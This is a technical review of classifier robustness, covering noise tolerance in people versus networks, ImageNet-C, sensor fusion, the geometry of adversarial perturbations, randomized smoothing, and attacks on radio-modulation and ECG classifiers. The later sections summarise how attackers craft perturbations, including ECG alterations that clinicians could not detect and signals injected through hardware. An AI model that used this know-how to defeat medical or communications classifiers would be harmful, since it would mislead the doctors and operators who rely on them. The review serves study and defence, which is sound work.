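The table makes the hand-engineered features look somewhat better than they are, because it reports whichever one did best under each condition, and that differs from one condition to the next. The colour histogram that did best under changes of scale averaged only 56.2% under changes of lighting. An engineer who knows what will vary can choose a formula that is unaffected by it, and rotation is easy to handle this way. With several changes at once, no formula in the test came close to the network. On irregular textures photographed in uncontrolled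 conditions, the gap grew to 29 points (60.8% against 31.6%).

Hand-engineered features were also better at telling very similar materials apart under fixed conditions. On 38 grades of wood flooring, the best hand-engineered features scored 75.1% and the best network scored 69.0%. Networks trained to recognise objects may discard the faint differences that separate two grades of oak.

These tests were easier than the raw food test. Bello-Cerezo and colleagues chose their training photographs at random, so a test photograph could share its lighting or angle with some of them. In the food experiment, the training and test squares had different lighting, except in the control test.

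By 2021 the gap between learned and hand-engineered features was very wide on everyday photographs. For *T1K+*, Cusano, Napoletano and Schettini (2021) asked volunteers to photograph 1,129 surfaces with their phones, varying the viewpoint and, where possible, the light. ResNet-50's features reached 82.3%, while the best hand-engineered features, a colour histogram, reached 42.5%. With only one training square per surface, the figures fell to 43.5% and 13.2%, so the learned features still led but needed examples of how each surface varies.

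None of these experiments added noise or blur. Cusano and colleagues suggest doing so next, and warn that the networks may then perform worse.

### People and networks in random noise

Experiments with object recognition had already given reason for that warning. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, had five students and three networks sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle. The students saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a burst of strong noise, which limits how much the brain can continue processing the image. This made their conditions more like those of the networks, which process each image in a single pass.

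The researchers turned the photographs grey and reduced their contrast to 30%. They then added uniform noise, a random number between −w and w, to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The power of this noise is w²/3. If the brightness of the original photograph has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical, a noise width w of 0.1 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 dB.

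| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people without noise and 31 points less accurate with it. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise width at which people and three networks would each be right about 46% of the time. The width was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet. Since noise power grows with the square of the width, people tolerated about 11 dB more noise than VGG-16 and 15 dB more than AlexNet.

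At a noise width of 0.35, each network also assigned most of the photographs to a single category. AlexNet labelled 92% of them "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 63% "dog". People continued to spread their answers over all 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. If so, the features that helped the networks with textures may hurt them here, because noise is a fine texture.

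People's lifetime of practice with rain, fog and snow can't fully explain why they outperformed the networks. The experiment also included a computer-generated distortion that scrambles parts of the image in a way nobody sees in daily life. At medium strength, people recognised 75% of the photographs and the networks recognised 38% on average.

Rodner, Simon and colleagues found the same weakness in tasks such as naming a bird's species (*Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*). Even a little random noise sharply reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, though VGG-19 was the most robust of the three.

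These networks had learned from photographs without added noise, so both experiments tested them on noise they hadn't seen in training. Neither experiment included hand-engineered features, which might have done even worse. The networks were designed in the first half of the 2010s, so the figures don't show how accurate current models are.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

One remedy is to train on noisy photographs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on the same 16 categories, each with a different kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast, rotation or uniform noise. Each copy was then far more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. The network's design therefore had not limited its accuracy under noise.

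The improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either kind did little better than guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues didn't measure how well people handle salt-and-pepper noise, but judged informally that people would do about as well as with uniform noise.

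Training on many distortions didn't prepare networks for new ones either. One network trained on eight kinds of image, including uniform noise, and did well on all of them. On salt-and-pepper noise, which it had not seen, it scored between 11% and 14%, where guessing gives 6%. When the researchers left out uniform noise instead, the network did poorly on that. A network trained on the missing noise scored above 70% on it, so the images still contained the information needed to recognise the objects.

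Two noises that look alike can require different treatment. If nine neighbouring pixels have a true brightness of 0.5 and salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white, their average rises to 0.61 but their median stays at 0.5. If uniform noise instead shifts each of the nine by up to 0.1 in either direction, the average is typically off by 0.019 and the median by 0.030. Discarding extreme pixels therefore works better for salt-and-pepper noise, while averaging all the pixels works better for uniform noise.

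Moderate uniform noise produces no pure black or white pixels, so a network that has learned to discard such pixels may treat the noise as real detail. A network that has learned to average pixels will spread each black or white pixel over its neighbours. The two kinds of noise are not equivalent even at equal power. In these low-contrast photographs, changing 20% of the pixels to black or white adds about as much noise power as uniform noise of width 0.39.

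This suggests that the networks learned to remove particular patterns of noise rather than a general way to separate an object from whatever covers it. Removing these patterns was enough to reduce their training error, so training did not require a more general method.

Training networks on a second distortion sometimes improved their results on other distortions. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that the variety of distortions was responsible, because they trained those networks for twice as long, and longer training on uniform noise alone also raised accuracy on that noise.

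Studies disagree about how much training on noise reduces accuracy on clean images. Rodner and colleagues report that it greatly reduced accuracy on clean photographs and helped only at high noise levels, if at all. They advise using training images with the same noise level as the images the system will meet. The networks trained on eight kinds of image, including clean colour photographs, reached high accuracy on all eight. Rodner's group randomly switched off parts of the training images, which resembles black specks more than Gaussian noise. Their disappointing result may partly be another case of training on one kind of noise failing to help with a different kind.

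### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

If training on one noise doesn't protect against another, a test of robustness needs many kinds of noise that the network hasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C for this purpose. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the random variation in photon counts) and impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper);
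- blur: an unfocused lens, frosted glass, motion and zooming;
- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- processing: changed contrast, elastic stretching, enlarged pixels and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five strengths, which makes 75 versions of the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the paper (2018), states that a network must not train on any of them.

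The main score is the corruption error averaged over all 15 corruptions. A network's corruption error is its errors divided by those of a reference network, AlexNet, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better. This division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, and the two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose AlexNet's error is 44% on clean photographs and 80% under some corruption, while a newer network's errors are 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 24)/(80 − 44), or 100%, because the corruption raises both networks' errors by 36 percentage points.

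These figures are invented, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. Relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, which appeared about three years later. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all photographs. This gives little support to the idea that better learned features are inherently less sensitive to noise.

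Hendrycks and Dietterich found several specific remedies that improved robustness more than newer designs did. Unexpectedly, one was a defence against deliberate attacks that attackers had already learned to get around. It still gave substantial protection against ordinary perturbations, an early sign that the two kinds of error are connected.

Small differences between published scores mean little, because *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that research groups have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways. That paper reports both a plain average of the errors and the score weighted by AlexNet's errors.

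The rule against training on the corruptions is also hard to apply strictly. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, so every network trained on them has seen some compression. A much larger collection of photographs from the web will also contain plenty of snow, fog, motion blur and grainy night scenes. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C partly because it has already seen similar corruptions. That would be useful in practice, but it would be evidence about matched noise, not unseen noise.

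ImageNet-C measures progress among deep networks, and its reference model is also a deep network. Its scores therefore can't show whether a shallow model with hand-engineered features would lose more or less accuracy under the same corruptions.

### One noisy sensor out of two

Self-driving cars combine several sensors partly because bad weather affects each type differently. In thick fog, an ordinary camera may show almost nothing, while a gated camera, which records only light returning from a chosen distance, still shows a pedestrian clearly. Adding a second sensor should therefore make the system more robust.

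It can do the opposite if a network merges the two signals before classifying them. *Robustness Against Unknown Noise for Raw Data Fusing Neural Networks*, by Bijelic, Muench and colleagues, addresses systems that merge camera and lidar (laser ranging) data, but its experiments use simpler pairs of images. One network received two different photographs, either both of cars or both of background such as road and buildings, and had to detect whether cars were present. Another had to detect whether a pedestrian was present from a brightness image and a depth image of the same scene.

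They trained dozens of versions on clean images and set each version's decision threshold so that 95% of its detections on clean test images were correct. They then added strong blur or Gaussian noise to only one image of each test pair. The table shows median recall, the share of cars or pedestrians that the networks detected.

| Noise in one image | Cars, ordinary training | Cars, mixed training | Pedestrians, ordinary training | Pedestrians, mixed training |
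|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Blur | 83.5% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.7% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 92.2% |

With ordinary training, Gaussian noise in one image made the networks miss more than half of the objects, even though the other image showed them clearly. Networks that used only one kind of pedestrian image had an average precision of at least 95% on clean data, so ignoring the noisy image would have been much better than combining it with the clean one.

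Bijelic and colleagues traced the problem to the background class. Background images vary so much that the networks learned to recognise a narrow range of features as "car" and to treat everything else as background. Noise moved a car's features out of that range, so the noisy image provided false evidence that no car was present. This outweighed the evidence from the clean image.

In their remedy, the mixed training in the table, they sometimes paired an image of a car with an image of background and labelled the pair "car". The network had to learn that an object in either image is enough. It then applied the same rule when noise made one image look like background, although its training had included neither noise nor blur.

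This worked where training on specific noises had failed, because the network learned how to combine its inputs rather than what a particular noise looks like. An engineer could get similar protection by running a separate detector on each sensor and combining the detectors' decisions with a fixed rule. Both methods depend on someone anticipating that one sensor might fail.

The method gave no benefit when both images were noisy, since neither then showed the object clearly. It also accepts objects that appear in only one image, which makes it harder to use one sensor to rule out the other's false alarms. Bijelic's group accepted this because they were trying to prevent missed objects rather than false detections.

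## Why a chosen perturbation needs far less power than random noise

The noise in the experiments so far did not depend on the classifier being tested. An attacker can fit a perturbation to the classifier, and simple geometry shows how much less power this takes than random noise.

### One direction out of 256

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A window of 128 radio samples contains 256 numbers, because each sample has an I and a Q value. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1, the threshold is zero and the total for one window is 64.

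An attacker who knows the weights can shift each number by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the total. The 256 shifts add up to 64, so slightly larger shifts change the class. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the total by only 0.25 × √256 = 4. Random shifts would have to be 16 times as large to change it by 64.

The same holds for any weights. Each input is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the input. The inputs whose weighted total equals the threshold form a flat boundary. The norm, or length, of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, so its power is proportional to the square of its norm.

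If an input lies at distance r from the decision boundary, a step just over r straight towards the boundary changes the class. In d dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction has d components whose squares add up to 1, so its component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d. Random noise therefore needs a norm of about r√d to change the class. For d = 256, that is 16 times the amplitude of the chosen perturbation, or 24 dB more power.

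A matched filter over 256 numbers has the same gain of 24 dB, and that gain applies to a chosen perturbation just as it does to the signal.

A classifier can have a large gap and still be hard to attack. Suppose a detector has to tell a known signal from its exact opposite. The boundary lies halfway between them, so an attacker needs as much power as the signal. Random noise with ten times the signal's power would cause only about 2 errors in 10 million windows, so the gap is large because the detector tolerates noise so well. Attacks need little power when r is small, such as when two classes have very similar signals. If the difference between two signals has 4% of the power of either one, a perturbation 20 dB weaker than the signal is enough to reach the boundary.

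### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

The boundaries of deep networks can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the result still holds approximately if the curvature is small enough. They also covered perturbations that are only partly random. In this case chance picks a subspace of m dimensions, and the attacker picks the best perturbation within it. The smallest one that succeeds has a norm of about

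r · √(d/m)

An attacker limited to m random dimensions out of d is adding random noise when m = 1 and has a free choice of perturbation when m = d. In a radio window with d = 256, an attacker limited to m = 16 needs a perturbation of norm 4r, where r is the norm needed with a free choice. That takes 12 dB more power than a free choice but 12 dB less than random noise.

To measure curvature, Fawzi and his co-authors consider the largest balls that touch the boundary at a point and lie entirely on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem requires

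κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on the confidence required. When m is at least 250, ζ is at most about 1.3. For two classes, the norm then lies between about 0.8 and 1.7 times r√(d/m) with a probability of at least 80%.

This condition requires the boundary's tightest bend to have a radius at least 500 times r when m is a hundredth of d. It is far stricter for a single random direction, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away. At the same confidence, ζ then exceeds 1,000, and in 256 dimensions the radius would have to be over a million times r. The theorem therefore covers partly random attacks much better than purely random noise.

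Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 inputs for each. When m is a hundredth of d, the formula predicts a norm of 10r, and the measured averages were between 10.4r and 11.0r. Two-dimensional slices through the networks' input spaces also showed nearly flat boundaries, except where three class regions met. The measured r is the smallest perturbation a search found, so the true distance may be shorter.

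Real attackers are rarely limited to a random subspace, because a loudspeaker or nearby transmitter systematically restricts what they can add. In one demonstration, researchers perturbed a photograph using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These combinations covered less than half a percent of the dimensions, but one still changed the network's answer to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph.

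### From an error rate to a distance

A classifier's error rate in random noise also indicates how close its boundary is. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value of t for which Φ(t) = p.

If independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ affects every input number, its component towards a flat boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when that component exceeds r, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for the distance gives

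r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. Typical noise in 256 dimensions has a norm of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, about seven times the distance. The table shows how the distance grows as the error rate falls at the same noise level.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary | Power of the noise relative to the smallest successful attack |
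|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.10 | 24 dB |
| 1% | 0.23 | 17 dB |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 14 dB |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 11 dB |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 6 dB |

Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only requires doubling the distance to the decision boundary. Even a classifier that made one error in 10¹⁵ noisy inputs would fail against a chosen perturbation with a quarter of the noise's power. The gap in power is wider for inputs with more numbers. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers, at a 1% error rate, the chosen perturbation needs 28 dB less power than the noise, instead of 17 dB less.

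Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether real networks follow this formula. For each test photograph, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that most favoured a mistake. For ordinary networks and networks trained on Gaussian noise, most distances were close to those expected from a flat boundary. The formula was least accurate for a network with adversarial training, which means training on examples perturbed to cause errors. That network's nearest errors were further away than predicted.

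The formula needs care when there are many classes. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25. The search found that error at 0.19, but it also found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024.

### What holds for boundaries of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an input, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, no boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one does.

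The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean input to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier in 256 dimensions is right everywhere inside a ball around the clean input and wrong everywhere outside it. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the ball has a radius of about 1.77, so the clean input is that far from the nearest error. Noisy copies lie about 1.6 from the centre, so they are only about 0.17 from an error. Conclusions about clean inputs therefore require measuring the shape of the decision boundary, as Fawzi's and Ford's groups did.

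This limitation matters less for sensors, because a received signal already contains noise. Suppose a radio classifier misclassifies 1% of the windows in which a certain transmission arrives with independent Gaussian noise. Then for at least half of those windows, some perturbation 17 dB weaker than the receiver's noise causes an error. This holds for any classifier with that error rate, deep or shallow.

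Ford and colleagues measured the distance from noisy photographs to the nearest error and found that five networks came close to the limit set by the inequality. A network near that limit can increase this distance only by making fewer errors on noisy inputs, which is largely how adversarial training increased it.

It is difficult to make progress this way. A network trained on small photographs with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new ones. Training on noise also reduced accuracy under some other conditions. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, an ordinary network scored 85.7%, compared with 55.3% for one with adversarial training and 19.4% for one trained on mild Gaussian noise.

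A network that resists chosen perturbations can still be less robust to random noise than an ordinary one. One network adversarially trained on handwritten digits resisted small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white. In Gaussian noise it scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%.

### Turning noise tolerance into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a defence based on the link between noise and attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier and run it on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

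If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with a norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With only two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for a flat boundary again. The reason is that a perturbation merely moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the same answer on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even that classifier keeps its majority until the move reaches R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

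Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 out of 100,000 copies receive the same answer. Then p_A is at least 98.9% with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees the answer against every perturbation with a norm below about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the guaranteed radius would be only about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can't rule out rare errors.

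This guarantee covers only perturbations much smaller than the noise needed to obtain it. An ImageNet photograph prepared for a typical network contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 194. The classifier must tolerate noise 45 dB stronger than the largest attack the guarantee rules out.

The table shows the accuracy lost on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one listed. A radius of 1.0 covers, for example, changing 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255 each. Sun, Mao and Vechev report the newer results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They tested a system by Carlini and colleagues that removes noise with a large generative model before classifying.

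| Radius | Cohen: σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | With denoiser: σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% | 1.0 | 56.0% | 24.0% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% | – | – | – |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The denoiser improved results at all three radii with available results. This image classifier was trained on clean inputs, unlike the speech recognisers that denoisers made worse.

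No single σ suits both small and large radii, so Sun and colleagues trained a second network to choose σ for each input and smoothed that network too. Their system certified 60.6% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. The system with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more photographs at every radius up to 1.5 but none at 2.0.

Computing the guarantee took Cohen's group 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Returning an answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification, with higher certified accuracy. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input. Its guarantees presumably depend on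 how good that approximation is, whereas the original theorem assumes nothing about the classifier.

A smoothing system's guarantee can become false if the system discards noisy copies that the classifier is unsure about, much as many sensor systems discard poor windows. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that if nine in ten copies are discarded and one answer gets 90% of the remaining votes, that answer has only 9% of all the votes.

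Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample takes a single number as input, adds noise with σ = 1, and keeps only the noisy copies below −1 or above 1. For an input of −0.1, applying the ordinary formula to the remaining votes gives a guaranteed radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Including the discarded copies in the total gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The researchers also found wrong guarantees of this kind in a published image system.

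### How much noise tolerance security would require

Noise tolerance can provide some security through smoothing, but the classifier may have to tolerate noise stronger than the signal. For example, a radio window might have 256 numbers and a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal. If 99% of the noisy copies receive the same label, ruling out such attacks requires added noise 17 dB stronger than the perturbation, or 7 dB stronger than the signal. O'Shea's network was right on only about half of its windows when the noise was 6 dB stronger than the signal. If performance on smoothed inputs were similar, at least about half of the windows would have no guarantee of a correct answer.

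Using less noise requires the copies to agree almost perfectly, and even if all 100,000 agreed, the noise would still have to be 2.5 dB stronger than the signal. Perturbations 20 dB weaker than the signal are a more realistic target. For those, 99% agreement would require added noise 3 dB weaker than the signal.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. For deep networks, the measurements suggest that the true distance is usually not much larger than the guaranteed one. Accuracy in ordinary noise therefore can't establish that a classifier is secure against attack. To establish that, the noise would have to be far stronger than the attack, and the classifier could misclassify very few of the noisy copies.

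Noise tests can still expose a bad defence. Ford's group tested several published defences that only made errors harder for a search to find, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Deep and shallow models

The derivation began with a linear classifier, so the gap isn't unique to deep learning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As the number of dimensions grows, the performance lost by making the model resist random perturbations vanishes, but the loss remains for chosen perturbations.

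An attacker changes the raw signal before the software computes hand-engineered features from it. Features such as variance or spectral power change smoothly with the signal, so a logistic regression on them usually has a smooth boundary in the space of raw signals. Fawzi's theorem applies if that boundary is flat enough. Decision trees and counts of zero crossings produce corners and jumps, which violate the theorem's condition, but the isoperimetric inequality and the smoothing guarantee still apply.

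The theory doesn't establish whether r is smaller for deep models than for models that use hand-engineered features. A feature can increase r if it is insensitive to the changes an attacker would make, or reduce r if it magnifies them, as a fourth power magnifies large values. Settling the question for a particular sensor requires attacking both kinds of model on the same signals.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that r is usually at most of order ‖x‖/√d in convolutional networks of fixed depth with random weights, as they are before training. Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the input and d is the number of values in it. A single step in the steepest direction finds a perturbation of that order that changes the answer. In a window of 256 numbers, it is about 24 dB weaker than the signal. For a random linear classifier,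 r is of the same order, so by this measure random deep networks are no more fragile than random shallow ones.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves a related result without assuming flat boundaries. A random network is as likely to give one answer as the other, and its first layer treats all rotations of the input alike. Each answer therefore covers a large share of the rotated inputs, and in high dimensions almost every point is close to any set that large. But the theorem requires many values at each position in the signal, and a radio sample has only two, I and Q. Daniely and Mehalel's proof also requires many channels, and neither proof covers trained networks.

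Depth may matter more for random noise. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) studies random networks whose inputs and internal values are all 1 or −1. When these networks grow wider at a fixed depth, flipping a tiny share of the inputs rarely changes the answer, but when the depth grows too, the answers before and after the flips become almost unrelated.

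If depth itself provided noise tolerance, we would expect the opposite. But Jonasson and colleagues also found that sufficiently strong correlations between the weights restore stability, and training creates correlations. In the trained speech network of Yu and colleagues, small disturbances shrank on average from layer to layer. Training must therefore account for much of deep networks' noise tolerance.

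Some limits on adversarial robustness apply to every classifier, even one that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives such limits from how the data in each class are distributed. Their practical importance depends on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes a similar bound for points on a high-dimensional sphere as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Real images have much more structure than points spread evenly over a sphere.

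Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer another explanation for small r. They estimated how many dimensions are filled by the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard network on small photographs, these inputs filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while the real photographs in a class filled only about 20. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every possible input. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the real photographs fill.

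The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The detector that tells a signal from its opposite also has regions that extend in all 256 dimensions, yet an attacker needs as much power as the signal has. In the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to support their argument, a full-dimensional region lies about 7 away from a random input on average, while the attacks in their tests have a norm of at most 1.7.

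## Attacks measured on sensor classifiers, and what defences preserve

Radio is a good place to measure how little power an attacker needs, because anyone with a transmitter can add a signal to what a receiver picks up. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) simulated such attacks on O'Shea's convolutional network for recognising modulations.

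They express the attacker's power in two ways. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the signal. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the background noise. In decibels,

PNR = PSR + SNR

At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal is as strong as the noise, so its PNR is 0 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation at or below the noise level as almost imperceptible to the receiver.

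### What the attacker knows

Their strongest attacker knows the network's weights and the exact signal, and tailors a perturbation to each window. When these perturbations were as strong as the noise, the network misclassified every window at all three noise levels tested. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced accuracy considerably.

A real attacker rarely knows a signal before it arrives, so Sadeghi and Larsson also computed one fixed perturbation to add to every window. This perturbation halved the network's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. Random jamming of the same power did far less damage, as expected. If the SNR is 10 dB, such jamming doubles the noise and lowers the SNR to 7 dB, where O'Shea's network works well.

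In a third version, the attacker had no access to the target network and didn't synchronise the perturbation with the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson computed the perturbation on a substitute network of a different design and shifted it by a random number of samples. It did almost as much damage as the version made with full knowledge. But Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, point out that this attacker still had the target network's entire training set.

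Flowers and his co-authors compared chosen and random perturbations on a similar network. A chosen perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB reduced accuracy to below the level of random guessing, and Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. The gap expected from geometry is much larger, at 24 dB for a window of 256 numbers, but that figure applies to the smallest perturbation that works on a given input. Their attack took a single step of preset size, changing every number by the same amount, and didn't search for the smallest perturbation.

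They also trained copies of the network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, longer windows gave higher accuracy. Under attack, the 512-sample network lost its lead once the perturbation was stronger than −55 dB relative to the signal. Above −15 dB the order was reversed, and the 128-sample network was the most accurate. A longer window averages out more random noise, but it also gives an attacker more values to change.

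### What transmission does to an attack

In the experiments described so far, the perturbation reached the classifier exactly as the attacker designed it. But a transmitted perturbation arrives weaker, and reflections change its amplitude and phase. When Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated these effects in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), perturbations made by Sadeghi and Larsson's method had almost no effect at low power.

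The attack worked again when the attacker knew the channel and accounted for it. But a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both receivers at once, the attacker had to design a perturbation for both channels.

Kim and colleagues found that knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the exact signal. They also tested an attacker who knew neither exactly and used a substitute network with an extra hidden layer. At high power, this attack did only about as well as one that ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's finding that an attacker barely needs to know the network therefore doesn't seem to carry over to fading channels.

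Small errors in timing and tuning also protect the classifier from attack. Flowers and colleagues found that moving the start of the window by four samples raised the network's accuracy by 20 points against a perturbation at −12 dB. A carrier offset of 0.001 of the sampling rate raised it by about 10 points. Sadeghi and Larsson's fixed perturbation tolerates shifts in time, so timing errors mainly weaken tailored perturbations.

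In Flowers's scenario, the attacker is the transmitter, which perturbs its signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper while still reaching its intended receiver. With BPSK and a perturbation at −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a very clean signal misidentified the modulation almost every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still identified it correctly 20% of the time. The transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep its error rate unchanged. With 16QAM, strong perturbations could hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

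### Altered heartbeats

If a doctor may look at an electrocardiogram, an attack must also leave it looking like something a heart could produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network trained on the handheld recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet contest. The network was 88% accurate on recordings held out from training, and they had full access to it. They smoothed their perturbations because standard methods leave square steps that no heart produces.

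The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the 250 pairs. When asked to tell the altered recordings from the originals, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 95% of the time when the recordings had been altered with the standard method.

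Han and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the altered recordings and smoothed the result. For 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked, this produced new versions that the network still misclassified, so these errors were not isolated points that a little extra noise would remove.

That attack took place entirely in software, but Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested one with real hardware in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. Their target was a network that classifies single heartbeats. Their equipment read the signal from an electrode on a volunteer's chest, estimated when the next beats would come and added a perturbation through a wire. One perturbation imitated premature beats that start in the upper part of the heart, and another imitated those that start in the lower chambers.

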